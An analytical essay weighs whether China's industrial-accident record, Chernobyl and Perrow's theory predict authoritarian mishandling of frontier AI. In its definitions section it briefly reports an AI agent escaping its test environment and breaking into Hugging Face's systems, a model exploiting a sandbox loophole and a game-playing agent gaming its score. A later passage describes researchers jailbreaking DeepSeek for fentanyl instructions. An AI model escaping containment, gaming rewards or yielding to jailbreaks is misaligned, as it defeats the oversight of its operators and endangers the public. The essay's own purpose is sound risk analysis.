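# How far accident records in physical industries predict authoritarian handling of frontier AI

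## The claim that accident records predict how a state will handle AI

Some analysts use a country's record of industrial accidents to forecast how it will handle advanced artificial intelligence. They usually make this forecast about China, using the Soviet Union as their model. They argue that states that hid and mishandled disasters in power stations, railways and public health will do the same with powerful AI systems. The best-known statement of this view is *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Drexel and Kelley wrote that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China".

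They open with Chernobyl. While the superpowers worried about each other's warheads, a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and "authoritarian crisis bungling" led to the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War at an obscure power station in Ukraine. They expect the rivalry over AI to hide a similar danger, because engineers may accidentally cause a catastrophe while governments are watching for AI weapons.

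Drexel and Kelley think this would happen in China partly because the public there is optimistic about AI. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. They also cite the Chinese government's haste. It wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they think that a challenger in a race between great powers accepts more risk than the incumbent. Their worst precedent is the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced industrialisation, and the famine that followed. But most of their evidence is about officials suppressing information. In the 1990s, local officials suppressed reports for years while at least a million people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, and many of those officials were promoted. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months.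 Drexel and Kelley argue that the result is "disaster amnesia", in which the public never hears enough about an accident to demand reform.

Drexel made the claim again a year later in *Catalyzing Crisis* (CNAS, 2024), written with a colleague, Caleb Withers. They wrote of an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" and attributed it to the Communist Party's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of news about accidents. Drexel returned to catastrophic risk in *Promethean Rivalry*, which CNAS published in April 2025.

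More than a decade earlier, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2011) had drawn the same kind of inference from a railway accident. It treated a high-speed rail crash that embarrassed Beijing that year as a symptom of weak management in general, and said China's other megaprojects needed review too.

The two main CNAS texts predate the current generation of models. In 2023 Drexel and Kelley wrote that China's AI drive had not yet produced any crisis, and in 2024 Drexel and Withers judged that AI systems did not yet change catastrophic risk much in any single domain. They argued from other industries because AI then had almost no accident record of its own, though it now has a short one.

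### Models, accidents and near misses

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model's *weights*, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model. Unlike a reactor, which stays where it was built, weights can be sent over a network, so one state can run a model that another made.

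An AI accident could take several forms. Drexel and Kelley give the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms temporarily wiped out a trillion dollars in stock value within minutes. A system may also pursue the wrong goal. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, described such a case in an interview with AI2050, the fellowship programme that supports his research. A program that OpenAI had set to play a boat-racing game learned to collect points by ramming the same three buoys over and over.

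AI researchers worry most about *loss of control*, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) pairs this incident with a Chinese one. According to the American firm Frontier Security, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during a cybersecurity test.

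None of this is a catastrophe as Drexel and Withers use the word. They mean an event that requires the highest level of state response, has effects that are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged", and causes large-scale loss of life or wealth.

*Safety culture*, a term from the study of industrial accidents, means an organisation's shared habits of noticing, reporting and acting on danger. Ding gives the example of American aviation, which encourages pilots and technicians to report what went wrong and protects them when they do. In China, fear of punishment kept people quiet, and Ding's early interviews suggest that the remedy was to punish people more for staying quiet.

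A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. It can warn people of a danger before anyone is hurt, if they heed it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had documented erosion of the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how NASA came to treat each safe return as further proof that the shuttle could fly.

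### Perrow's two conditions

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason why good habits may not be enough. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that some systems are bound to have accidents, which he called "normal". Such systems meet two conditions.

One condition is *complex interactions*, in which parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor quickly understand. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, the indicators gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and operators made decisions based on a mistaken picture of the reactor. The other is *tight coupling*, in which steps follow each other so fast, and with so little slack, that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it, as in the flash crash. Where both conditions hold, a major accident grows more probable over time whatever people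 do to increase safety, according to the summary of Perrow's book in AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019). Extra safeguards can even make things worse, because each adds parts that may interact.

Whether frontier AI meets both conditions depends a good deal on what people connect it to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies Perrow's theory to catastrophic AI risk in general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies it to a particular deployment must describe the interactions there. A model that drafts letters for a clerk to check has plenty of slack, while hundreds of agents with write access to a power grid's controls would have very little. Engineers have also disputed the theory itself. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from systems safety, argues that Perrow was needlessly pessimistic about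 what engineers can do.

The theory fits poorly with the claim about authoritarian states, because it places the danger in the system, whoever runs it. If frontier AI meets both conditions, careful operators will have serious accidents too, and the type of government will matter mostly for what happens after an accident.

### The argument in steps

Drexel and Kelley were writing for a magazine and did not number their premises. Reconstructed, the argument goes roughly like this:

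1. Authoritarian states suppress bad news and lack independent checks, such as a free press, that would force operators to correct their mistakes.
2. These conditions caused the industrial accidents of such states, or made them much worse.
3. The same conditions hold for the people who build and run AI there.
4. Therefore AI accidents are likelier in authoritarian states than elsewhere.

Testing the causal claim about past accidents (premise 2) requires choosing which industries and years to include and what denominator to use for accident rates. A list of notorious disasters would make almost any large industrial country look bad. The claim that the same conditions hold for AI (premise 3) depends on whether the causes of past accidents are present in AI companies and whether AI developers can obtain whatever made some dangerous industries safe.

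A state that suppresses bad news (premise 1) also makes its accident statistics unreliable, which is a problem for both supporters and critics of the argument. A short list may reflect few accidents or effective censorship. The premises also omit a motive that could have the opposite effect. A government that wants control over everything powerful may want control over AI as well.

The conclusion could be tested more directly against how China and other countries have handled AI so far. It also needs an estimate of how much higher the risk is, because a risk one fifth higher than elsewhere would justify very different policies from a risk ten times higher.

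The conclusion is comparative, so bad conditions in China do not establish it unless conditions elsewhere are better. Barkett and colleagues study only American organisations (NASA, the industry and regulator behind Three Mile Island, and Boeing with its regulator). They find the same drift towards failure in today's frontier laboratories, where commercial competition drives it. For the conclusion to hold, authoritarian rule would have to make failure even more likely. Drexel and Kelley partly concede the point, saying that the United States also runs a high risk of damaging failures because it pioneers new capabilities.

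The article's conclusion also covers authoritarian states in general, "from Chernobyl to COVID", but it is based on many Chinese cases and very few from anywhere else. Applying it to other authoritarian states is an extrapolation.

### Careless practice, concealment and failure to learn

"China will handle AI badly" can mean at least three things: carelessness, with developers skipping tests and dismissing warnings before anything has gone wrong; concealment, with officials hiding an accident while it unfolds and afterwards; or a failure to learn, so that the same accident happens again. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley described something close to all three when she spoke of a loose safety culture, chronic crisis mismanagement and "state-induced disaster amnesia". She also likened China's position in AI to the Soviet Union's in nuclear power.

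This literature usually treats careless practice, concealment and failure to learn together, but the evidence for them is uneven. For careless practice, Drexel and Kelley cite scandals such as the toxic toothpaste of 2007 and the poisoned infant formula of 2008, but give no rates or comparisons. Their case for concealment is much stronger. The first recorded COVID case in Wuhan was in December 2019, but the government did not acknowledge that the virus could spread between people until January 20, 2020, by which time seven million people had travelled out of the city. Their best example of failure to learn is that the government spent $850 million after SARS on public-health mechanisms meant to prevent another cover-up, yet these did not prevent the delay over COVID.

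So most of the strong cases are about disease. They are good evidence of what officials do with bad news, but poor evidence of whether an AI company tests its models properly before release.

It matters which forecast one has in mind, because they enter the sum in different places:

catastrophes = accidents × share of accidents that escalate

Suppose two countries each have ten serious AI accidents, and one contains nine while the other contains six. The second country has four catastrophes to the first's one, although its developers were no more careless. Concealment alone could produce that gap. Drexel and Withers also count mismanagement among the marks of a catastrophe, so a state that mismanages crises will have more catastrophes partly by definition. Their "outsized likelihood" could be correct even if Chinese laboratories were as careful as American ones. Failure to learn from accidents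 has a slower effect, by raising the number of later accidents.

Concealment and inadequate testing also need different remedies. Drexel and Kelley suggest that the United States monitor advanced AI laboratories abroad, as it has monitored Chinese biological laboratories, reactors and space operations. Monitoring would help against concealment but would do little to make anyone test a model more thoroughly.

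### Building, buying, downloading or stealing a model

An obvious objection to the article in 2023 was that China trailed the United States and so lacked the most dangerous models. Drexel and Kelley replied that advanced models are easy to steal, copy or clone, and that whoever does so can remove their safety features. This is fair, but it changes what one should forecast, because how a state gets a model affects which failures it could have.

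A state whose own companies build a frontier model is the first to see the model's odd behaviour and has to work out unaided what the model can do. All three forecasts apply fully in this case, and the comparison with an industry that designs and runs its own plants is closest. If a state buys access instead, the model usually stays on the seller's computers, and the seller can watch how the customer uses it and cut the customer off. Concealing problems is also harder for the state when a foreign company holds the logs.

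No seller monitors someone who downloads an open model, one whose maker has published the weights. The model comes with the maker's safety training and the maker's mistakes, so an accident in one country may begin with carelessness in another. A thief gets the weights without the maker's help or monitoring tools and has a reason to hide the model's existence, so concealment starts before anything goes wrong. Physical industry offers a partial precedent. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2011 that China had based its high-speed rail programme on acquired technology.

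### How the claim has fared

Chernobyl has since become a common term in AI circles, but its meaning has changed. At a 2026 conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, researchers from China and the United States warned of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) quotes a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as saying that AI does not need one. The Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), identifies him as Stephen Casper and explains that the phrase covers both a disaster and a lasting loss of public trust, though Casper did not specify what event would qualify. Western AI leaders have the same fear, according to Futurism's *Blast Radius*. Used this way, the phrase describes something that could happen to anyone's AI, so its popularity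 is not evidence that it is most likely in authoritarian states.

The original claim has drawn criticism for its effect on US policy. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race with China serves to justify discarding long-established safety frameworks, and cites Drexel and Kelley as one example. They are a poor example, because they advise American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work.

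Ding questions the evidence itself. He told AI2050 that China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, and often leads the world. He understands why Chernobyl and the lack of democratic safeguards lead people to expect an AI accident in China, but the record in at least some high-risk industries does not support that expectation.

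## Choosing which accident record to use

Ding and his co-author Li set out Ding's evidence in a study accepted for publication in January 2026, comparing three dangerous industries in China: nuclear power, civil aviation and chemicals. Anyone who looked at only one of these could make a confident forecast about Chinese AI, but choosing another industry would change the forecast.

### Reactors, aircraft and chemical plants

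By the end of 2020, China's power reactors had run for a combined 407 years with no event above level 2 on the international scale for nuclear events, which goes up to 7. Level 2 covers incidents well short of an accident. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both 7s. Chinese plants were also rising on the indicators the industry uses to compare operators.

Chinese civil aviation had 183.3 incidents per million flight hours in 1994 and 28.4 in 2008. These rates already account for the enormous growth in flying over those years, and luck is not a plausible explanation for the drop. If incidents happen independently, their number in a given period varies by roughly its square root, so a million flight hours that should produce 183 incidents will usually produce between about 156 and 210, far more than 28. However, incidents are much less serious than crashes, and the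 comparison ends in 2008, so it does not cover the China Eastern crash in Guangxi in March 2022, which killed all 132 people on board.

The number of chemical accidents fell as well. Yet explosions at a hazardous-goods warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed more than 170 people in 2015, and an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, killed at least 78 in 2019. A simple count gives an accident that kills one worker the same weight as Tianjin. If one country has a hundred accidents that each kill one person, and another has nine such accidents and one that kills 170, the second country has a tenth as many accidents but nearly twice as many deaths.

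Drexel and Kelley's claim is about catastrophes, so it depends much more on large accidents than on small ones. Unfortunately, large accidents are also the rarest in any record.

### Coal, and the accidents of 2026

Coal mining used to be the obvious example for pessimists, because China's official figures showed more than 6,000 coal mine deaths a year in the early 2000s. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, dates the improvement in safety from 2003 and concludes that the official data could hardly look as they do unless the mines had become much safer. He attributes the improvement partly to China's growing wealth and to changes in its labour market and the coal industry's financial health.

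Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, put less trust in what they call China's "new safety narrative", and point to cover-ups and underreporting. They and Wright can both be right. By about 2020 the official toll had fallen to a few hundred deaths a year. Hidden deaths could make the true toll much higher, but mine owners and officials would have to hide thousands of deaths every year to cancel the improvement. They do hide some information. In October 2026 two local officials were found to have falsified the time of a mine accident, according to China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026).

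Then, in May 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi province killed 82 workers. It was China's deadliest mine accident in over a decade, and the county's party chief had inspected the mine only a few months earlier, according to Zhang's *In China's coal country, party chief called to account after fatal safety* (2026). The National Mine Safety Administration had already put the mine on a list of disaster-prone mines in 2024, according to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026).

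At the official rate of the early 2000s, Chinese coal mines killed 82 people about every five days, so safety has improved greatly even with this explosion. But regulators had identified the mine as dangerous two years before it exploded, and a forecaster worried about ignored warnings should give that more weight than the trend.

Other industries also had deadly accidents. An explosion at a fireworks plant in Changsha killed at least 37 people that same May. In July, a fire at a shoe factory in Jinjiang killed 28 of the 239 people in the building, and a fire official said shoe-sole material piled in the stairwells had hindered the firefighters. AP's *A shoe factory fire that killed 28 highlights China's persisting worker safety* (2026) reports these accidents along with the official total for 2025: 18,261 deaths in nearly 20,000 workplace accidents, fewer deaths than in 2024.

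That total has to be divided by the number of workers before it can be compared with another country's, and even then the comparison may mislead. China has more than 700 million workers, so 18,261 deaths comes to about 2.5 per 100,000, while the official American rate in recent years has been about 3.5. The Chinese rate is probably lower because the two countries count different deaths (American statisticians include road crashes and homicides on the job) and because some Chinese deaths are never counted, not because Chinese workplaces are safer. Official totals like these are close to useless for ranking countries, but they can show a trend within one country if its definitions stay the same.

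### Comparing many countries at once

Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, all happened in democracies, so famous disasters do not settle the comparison either. It is better to compare many countries over many years and test whether political institutions make a difference, other things being equal. A few researchers have done something close to this.

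McLean and Whang (2020), in *Do sanctions spell disaster?*, studied how economic sanctions affect technological safety in the countries they target. They expected two opposite effects. Sanctions reduce economic activity, so factories run less and have fewer chances to go wrong. Sanctions also cut companies' revenues, so companies spend less on safety. McLean and Whang expected the second effect to be larger unless the government stepped in to enforce safety rules. They argued that elected governments have more reason to do so, because citizens can more easily remove them. As they expected, the damage from accidents under sanctions rose in nondemocratic countries but not in democracies.

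This finding is the closest to direct support for the claim about authoritarian states, and it includes a plausible mechanism. But it concerns how governments respond to sanctions, which are one kind of economic pressure, and two countries could respond to them very differently yet have the same accident rate in ordinary years. McLean and Whang also measured damage, which depends on both the number of accidents and the severity of each, so the result does not separate carelessness by operators from poor emergency response.

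Corruption may matter more directly. Yamamura (2011), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, used an international disaster database that counts industrial, transport and miscellaneous accidents. His main analysis covered 86 countries from 1984 to 2008. In a given year most countries had no such disaster, but one had 71. The average was 1.70, with a standard deviation of 4.76, and counts as uneven as that rule out the simplest statistical model, in which the variance equals the mean. Yamamura used a negative binomial model, which allows for extra variation. In simplified form, it estimates the expected number of disasters in country *i* and year *t* as

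expected disasters = exp(*a* × corruption + *b* × income + *c* × population + … + *u*ᵢ + *m*ₜ)

The omitted terms are the size of government, openness to trade and industry's share of the economy. The term *u*ᵢ accounts for everything about a country that stays constant over the period, and *m*ₜ for whatever affected all countries in a given year. Yamamura found that more corruption was associated with more disasters, and the result held when he allowed for reverse causation.

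He suggests two ways this could happen. Officials sell licences to people who could not pass the test, so less competent people fly planes and run plants. Corrupt officials also prefer new construction to maintenance, because construction makes bribes easier to collect. Recent Chinese cases fit the general idea. ABC News reported that investigators opened a corruption inquiry into Shanxi's top mine-safety official after the Liushenyu explosion. In October 2026, courts sentenced 41 people over fatal accidents at iron mines in the same province, for offences that included bribery and failing to report accidents, according to China Daily's *41 sentenced over fatal mine accidents* (2026).

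Yamamura's result is hard to use as evidence against authoritarian states. The term *u*ᵢ absorbs whatever is constant about a country, so the model compares each country mainly with itself in other years. A country that was authoritarian throughout therefore contributes nothing to an estimate of the effect of authoritarian rule. Yamamura included these country terms partly to control for democracy. His finding concerns corruption, which varies a great deal among dictatorships and among democracies.

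Wealth further complicates the choice of record. *Man-made disasters*, a cross-national study of culture and institutions, supports a "safety Kuznets curve", in which safety worsens early in industrialisation and then improves as incomes rise. It also links safety to cultural traits, such as a society's discomfort with uncertainty, and to how readily people avoid the law. Each major accident also tends to kill more people in industrialising countries. The Soviet Union of 1986, the India of 1984 and the China of the early 2000s were all industrial countries with modest incomes, so Bhopal fits the curve about as well as the Chinese mines do, while Three Mile Island and Fukushima, both in rich countries, fit it badly.

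Opening an economy to the world seems to have its own effect on industrial accidents. *Dying for Globalization?* (Blanton and Peksen, 2017) examined major industrial accidents in 137 countries from 1971 to 2012 and found them more likely in more globalised economies. The policies that removed barriers to trade and capital had a stronger effect than trade and investment. China opened its economy and industrialised at the same time, under one party, so its history cannot show how much each contributed to the danger. The cross-country studies set out to measure the effects of sanctions, corruption, globalisation and culture, and they do not estimate the effect of authoritarian rule either. A forecaster who treats China's mining accidents of 2003 as evidence about the Communist Party attributes entirely to the party what may have been largely an effect of income.

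### What a clean record can prove

Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that even a badly run fleet of reactors will usually go a long time without one. This weakens what looks like the best counterexample to the pessimists, which is that China has run nuclear power, the industry of Chernobyl, for decades without a serious accident.

Suppose accidents happen at a constant rate of *r* per reactor-year, independently of each other. The chance of none in *T* reactor-years is then *e*^(−*rT*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the 95 percent level that statisticians usually use, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *r*:

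*e*^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20) / *T* ≈ 3 / 407 ≈ 0.0074

The statistical "rule of three", which divides three by the number of trials, gives an upper limit of about 0.7 percent per reactor per year. At that rate, a fleet of 50 reactors would have a serious accident every two or three years, too often to be considered safe. A common goal for existing reactors is core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. Showing from experience alone that a fleet meets this goal would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, but all the world's power reactors together have run for only about 20,000. Engineers therefore estimate such risks by modelling how components fail, and regulators act without waiting for enough operating experience to accumulate.

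The same formula gives the chance that a fleet of a given quality would have produced China's clean record:

| True rate of serious accidents | Expected number in 407 reactor-years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.4 | 26% |
| 1 in 136 | 3.0 | 5% |

If someone initially thinks Chinese reactors are equally likely to meet the goal of one in 10,000 or to be ten times worse, 407 quiet reactor-years should raise their estimate of the chance that the reactors meet the goal from 50 to 59 percent. The record supports only about this small an increase, and if anything less, because the calculation treats reactors as independent. Reactors that share a site or a design can fail together, as three did at Fukushima.

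Ding and Li's aviation figures are much better evidence than their nuclear accident figure, although the nuclear one sounds more impressive, because the aviation rate summarises many events while the nuclear record contains none of the events that matter. For nuclear plants, the indicators operators use to compare them are more useful than the accident record, since they measure things that happen often.

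### The warning of 2011

People have made this kind of forecast before, and enough time has passed to check its accuracy. On July 23, 2011, lightning disabled a high-speed train near Wenzhou, and another train ran into it, pushing four cars off a viaduct. At least 39 people died. Six days later, the Carnegie Endowment published *Wenzhou Crash Shows the Dangers of China's Nuclear Power Ambitions* (Tu and Livingston 2011), a commentary on the crash that warned mainly about nuclear reactors.

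The head of the Shanghai railway bureau had blamed a badly designed signalling system and undertrained staff. On an earlier high-speed line, a German expert had asked for two to three months of driver training, but the drivers were told to finish in ten days to save time. Tu and Livingston saw the same haste in nuclear power. China had 10.8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and an official target of 40 by 2020, and industry groups were talking about 70, 86 or even more than 100. The country was importing French, Canadian, Russian and American reactor designs at once, which makes operation and maintenance harder, and nobody in the political system was strong enough to restrain the industry.

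Two weeks later, Tu (2011) explained in *A Warning for China's Nuclear Sector* why we should be able to learn about nuclear power from high-speed rail. Both involve huge, complex engineering projects, have the support of senior leaders, and grew by trading access to the Chinese market for foreign technology. He recommended concentrating on one or two reactor designs and keeping the 40-gigawatt target unchanged.

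These are reasonable grounds for comparison, but most of them also apply to China's civil aviation. It was also complex, growing fast, important to the state and dependent on foreign technology, since Chinese airlines mostly flew Boeing and Airbus aircraft. By 2011, its incident rate had fallen by more than four-fifths. An analyst who started from aviation's record could have used Tu's reasons to predict that China's reactors would be safe.

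By the end of 2020 China had about 50 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in operation, more than the target Tu wanted to keep but much less than the industry had hoped for. It still ran several foreign reactor designs alongside its own. No Chinese power reactor is known to have had a serious accident since the warning. China has also had no other known high-speed rail collision on the scale of Wenzhou, although its network is now several times as long.

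This evidence does not show that Tu and Livingston were wrong. They gave no probability or date, and warned only of what might follow if China resumed its nuclear expansion without learning from the railways. In March 2011, a few days after the Fukushima disaster began, the government had already stopped approving new plants until it had revised its safety rules. Lam, Cheung and colleagues (2023) found that official concern about nuclear accidents then rose sharply, based on newspaper coverage and a review of the industry's performance and the state's governance of it. If the state became more careful, the condition in the forecast was not met, and warnings like Tu's may have helped.

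China's clean record doesn't refute the pessimists either. If Chinese reactors were ten times as dangerous as the usual goal allows, they would still have had a 67 percent chance of a clean record up to 2020. China has probably added some 300 reactor-years since then, which lowers that chance to about half. The years without an accident are therefore mild evidence against the pessimists, and more such years would strengthen it. A single accident would change the estimate far more than all the accident-free years so far.

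Tu and Livingston noted that three of the world's four leading nuclear economies, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, had suffered major accidents within about three decades. Two of these three were democracies, so Tu and Livingston should have been more careful about blaming the political system.

### Rules for choosing a record

No rule will produce the one correct industry to compare with AI. Some rules do make it harder to choose an industry because it gives the answer one wanted:

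1. **Name the shared feature before looking at the accidents.** Someone who expects AI to consist of many small firms that local officials supervise badly has a reason to look at mines and chemical plants. Someone who expects a few large firms under close central supervision has a reason to look at nuclear power. Either expectation can be checked against the AI industry itself, whereas "both are dangerous technologies" cannot be checked against anything.

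2. **Ask who else has the feature.** If an industry with a good record shares it too, as aviation did in 2011, then the feature does not explain the bad record and the forecast should include both.

3. **Compare like with like in income and date.** The right comparison for a Chinese mine in 2003 is a mine in another country that was then about as rich. Chernobyl is now forty years old, and the state that ran it no longer exists. It can still illustrate how officials suppress bad news, but it says little about the accident rate of a Chinese company in 2026.

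4. **Match the measure to the forecast.** Rates of small incidents bear on careless practice. For concealment and poor crisis management, the better measure is how much damage follows once an accident has begun. A failure to learn should appear as repeated accidents with the same cause, or as accidents at places that inspectors had already marked as dangerous, like Liushenyu.

5. **Work out how many accidents the record would contain if the pessimists were right.** Multiply the rate they fear by the amount of activity. If the result is well below three, a clean record cannot rule out their view. For Chinese reactors ten times worse than the goal, it was 0.4 by the end of 2020.

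## Testing whether the causes of past accidents apply to AI developers

An accident count reflects both people's behaviour and the dangers of what they handle. Chinese coal mines killed thousands of people a year partly because coal seams give off explosive gas, which is irrelevant to AI. The effect of a particular cause is easier to apply to another industry. Suppose workers who are afraid to report problems leave half of all hazards uncorrected, while workers who are not afraid leave a tenth. In an industry with ten serious hazards a year, that means five uncorrected hazards instead of one, and in an industry with a thousand, it means 500 instead of 100. Fear multiplies the number of uncorrected hazards by five in both. Nobody knows how many hazards frontier AI will produce, so forecasters cannot use another industry's accident count, but they might be able to use the ratio if fear has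 the same effect in an AI company. They can also look for this fear in AI companies now, before a serious accident happens.

Evidence about the causes of accidents is limited because it comes from disasters. Investigators who read the files of a destroyed plant nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. The files of plants that never exploded probably contain ignored warnings too, but few people read them. We can therefore learn a good deal from known causes about how accidents happen, but much less about how often they happen.

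### What the operators at Chernobyl did not know

Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design. Its emergency button drove control rods into the core to absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. But each rod had a length of graphite attached below its absorbing part, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than the water it displaced. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. If most of the rods were fully withdrawn, pressing the button could raise the reactor's power.

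Engineers measured this effect in late 1983, while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl itself. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, describes what happened next. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote it to revise their first report, and it includes the findings of a Soviet commission. The reactor's chief designer told every RBMK plant about the effect and said he would limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed the limit or changed the rods, and the plants did not add his recommended precautions to their operating instructions. INSAG-7 concludes that people had apparently forgotten the matter.

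The design institute's letter of February 2, 1984, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in English, helps explain why. The director of the Chernobyl plant was on the mailing list. The institute's deputy head described the effect accurately, but called it "a known phenomenon" and said that decisions on it had already been made. He added that nobody had ever seen the effect when all the rods dropped together, because a few dozen normally stood partway into the core and their movement outweighed it. This reasoning held only while operators kept enough rods partway in, and he did not say what would happen if they didn't.

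So the information reached the director's office but not the control room. The operators had a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought its purpose was to spread the power evenly. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. Soviet researchers calculated after the accident that the emergency shutdown button would have strongly reduced the reaction with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, but would have accelerated it for the first eight seconds with the equivalent of seven. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of rods was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

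On April 26, 1986, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn, an operator at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods were probably a decisive factor in the power surge, though nobody might ever know for certain what started it. Within a month and a half, Soviet officials announced the main technical remedies, including a new minimum of 30 rods in the core. Yet in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. Western analysts seem to have been the first to suggest the flaw publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. A Soviet nuclear-safety insider later told Nuclear Engineering International that he and his colleagues had suspected the official causes were false because of the upgrades to the other RBMK reactors.

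After an earlier accident, at the Leningrad plant in 1975, officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. A commission set up afterwards understood that the reactor's design was at fault, and recommended further study of whether its shutdown system was adequate. The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy wanted an additional, faster system. But nobody told the people in charge of RBMK plants what had really caused the accident.

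The Soviet commission assumed that the designers knew about the flaw but had never worked out how bad the consequences could be. Secrecy made this mistake much harder to correct, because the people with the most reason to question the designers' judgement didn't know about the flaw.

In AI, the company that trains a model is in the designer's position, and a hospital or ministry that uses it is in the operator's. The company may know about a dangerous behaviour and not tell its customers, or tell them in the same reassuring tone as the 1984 letter. Where one company both trains and runs a model, there is no separate operator to warn, but one team can still fail to tell another.

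The larger difference is that outsiders can often test a model themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open model and try to get harmful output from it, whereas Soviet operators could not build a second reactor to test the control rods. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, did roughly this in late 2025 with the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In about five minutes, its researchers obtained instructions for making fentanyl with an old *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. They also found a figure in DeepSeek's own technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models. They complained that DeepSeek had buried the figure. That is bad practice, but it differs from the failure at Chernobyl because DeepSeek published the weakness and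 a foreign group could check it.

I think this cause applies only partly to AI developers. It hardly applies to open models, which the China Media Project calls a Chinese trademark. It applies fully to models that a military programme runs in secret, and almost as much to models that a private laboratory in any country keeps for its own use.

### Output targets and the hurry to catch up

The test that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor should have taken place before the reactor started commercial operation in December 1983. It was meant to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power the cooling pumps if the plant lost electricity.

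On the day before the Chernobyl accident, the staff had reduced the reactor to half power when the grid's dispatcher forbade them to go lower, because another power station was late in starting up. Dyatlov, the senior officer on duty on the night of the accident, described this order in *How it was* (1991). The reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours, which helped to make it unstable by the time the test began. The Soviet commission found that rewards and penalties encouraged staff to put producing electricity before safety whenever the two conflicted. The designers had also put electricity first when they built the emergency system to lower the power gradually in most emergencies, because a sudden shutdown would have disrupted the grid.

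China's cabinet, the State Council, has set targets for AI as well. It wants AI to reach 70 percent penetration of the economy and society within two years, according to the China Media Project. Provincial governments have often put such demands from the central government ahead of safety. They let factories break environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, and under zero-COVID local authorities ignored basic safety precautions, sometimes with fatal results.

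The group's AI example is Hello, a bike-sharing company that moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 of them by 2027. About six months later, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan province. Someone in the industry said the company could not have gathered enough road data that quickly. The case illustrates haste well, but it is poor evidence about authoritarian states, since an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

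A target for AI adoption rewards officials for getting AI into more offices, factories and hospitals, whether or not anyone has checked how it behaves there. In Perrow's terms, these officials are adding interactions and may be removing slack. I therefore think this cause transfers fully to *deployment*, the use of models in real work.

Pressure to meet official targets applies less clearly to the companies that train frontier models, because the adoption target does not set release dates for their models. Their haste comes mainly from competing with each other and with American companies, which are in a hurry for the same reason. Barkett and colleagues think that the pressure on frontier laboratories has few precedents outside wartime.

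An older argument, from the risk analysis pioneer Chauncey Starr, is that autocracies and democracies value safety differently. Starr thought a government could consider only the total harm to society, or could also consider how much harm any one person should have to bear. Under the second approach, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, though the number of lost days is the same. He thought autocratic governments relied too heavily on the total, while democracies used a mixture of both. If he was right, an authoritarian government in a hurry would accept risks to individuals that a democracy would refuse.

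In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West revive Starr's argument and use it to criticize the United States. They argue that American AI companies now decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, with little public deliberation, as Starr expected would happen in an autocracy. The comparison seems too strong to me, since American voters and legislators can still take the decision back. But it does weaken any claim that haste over AI is a distinctly authoritarian habit.

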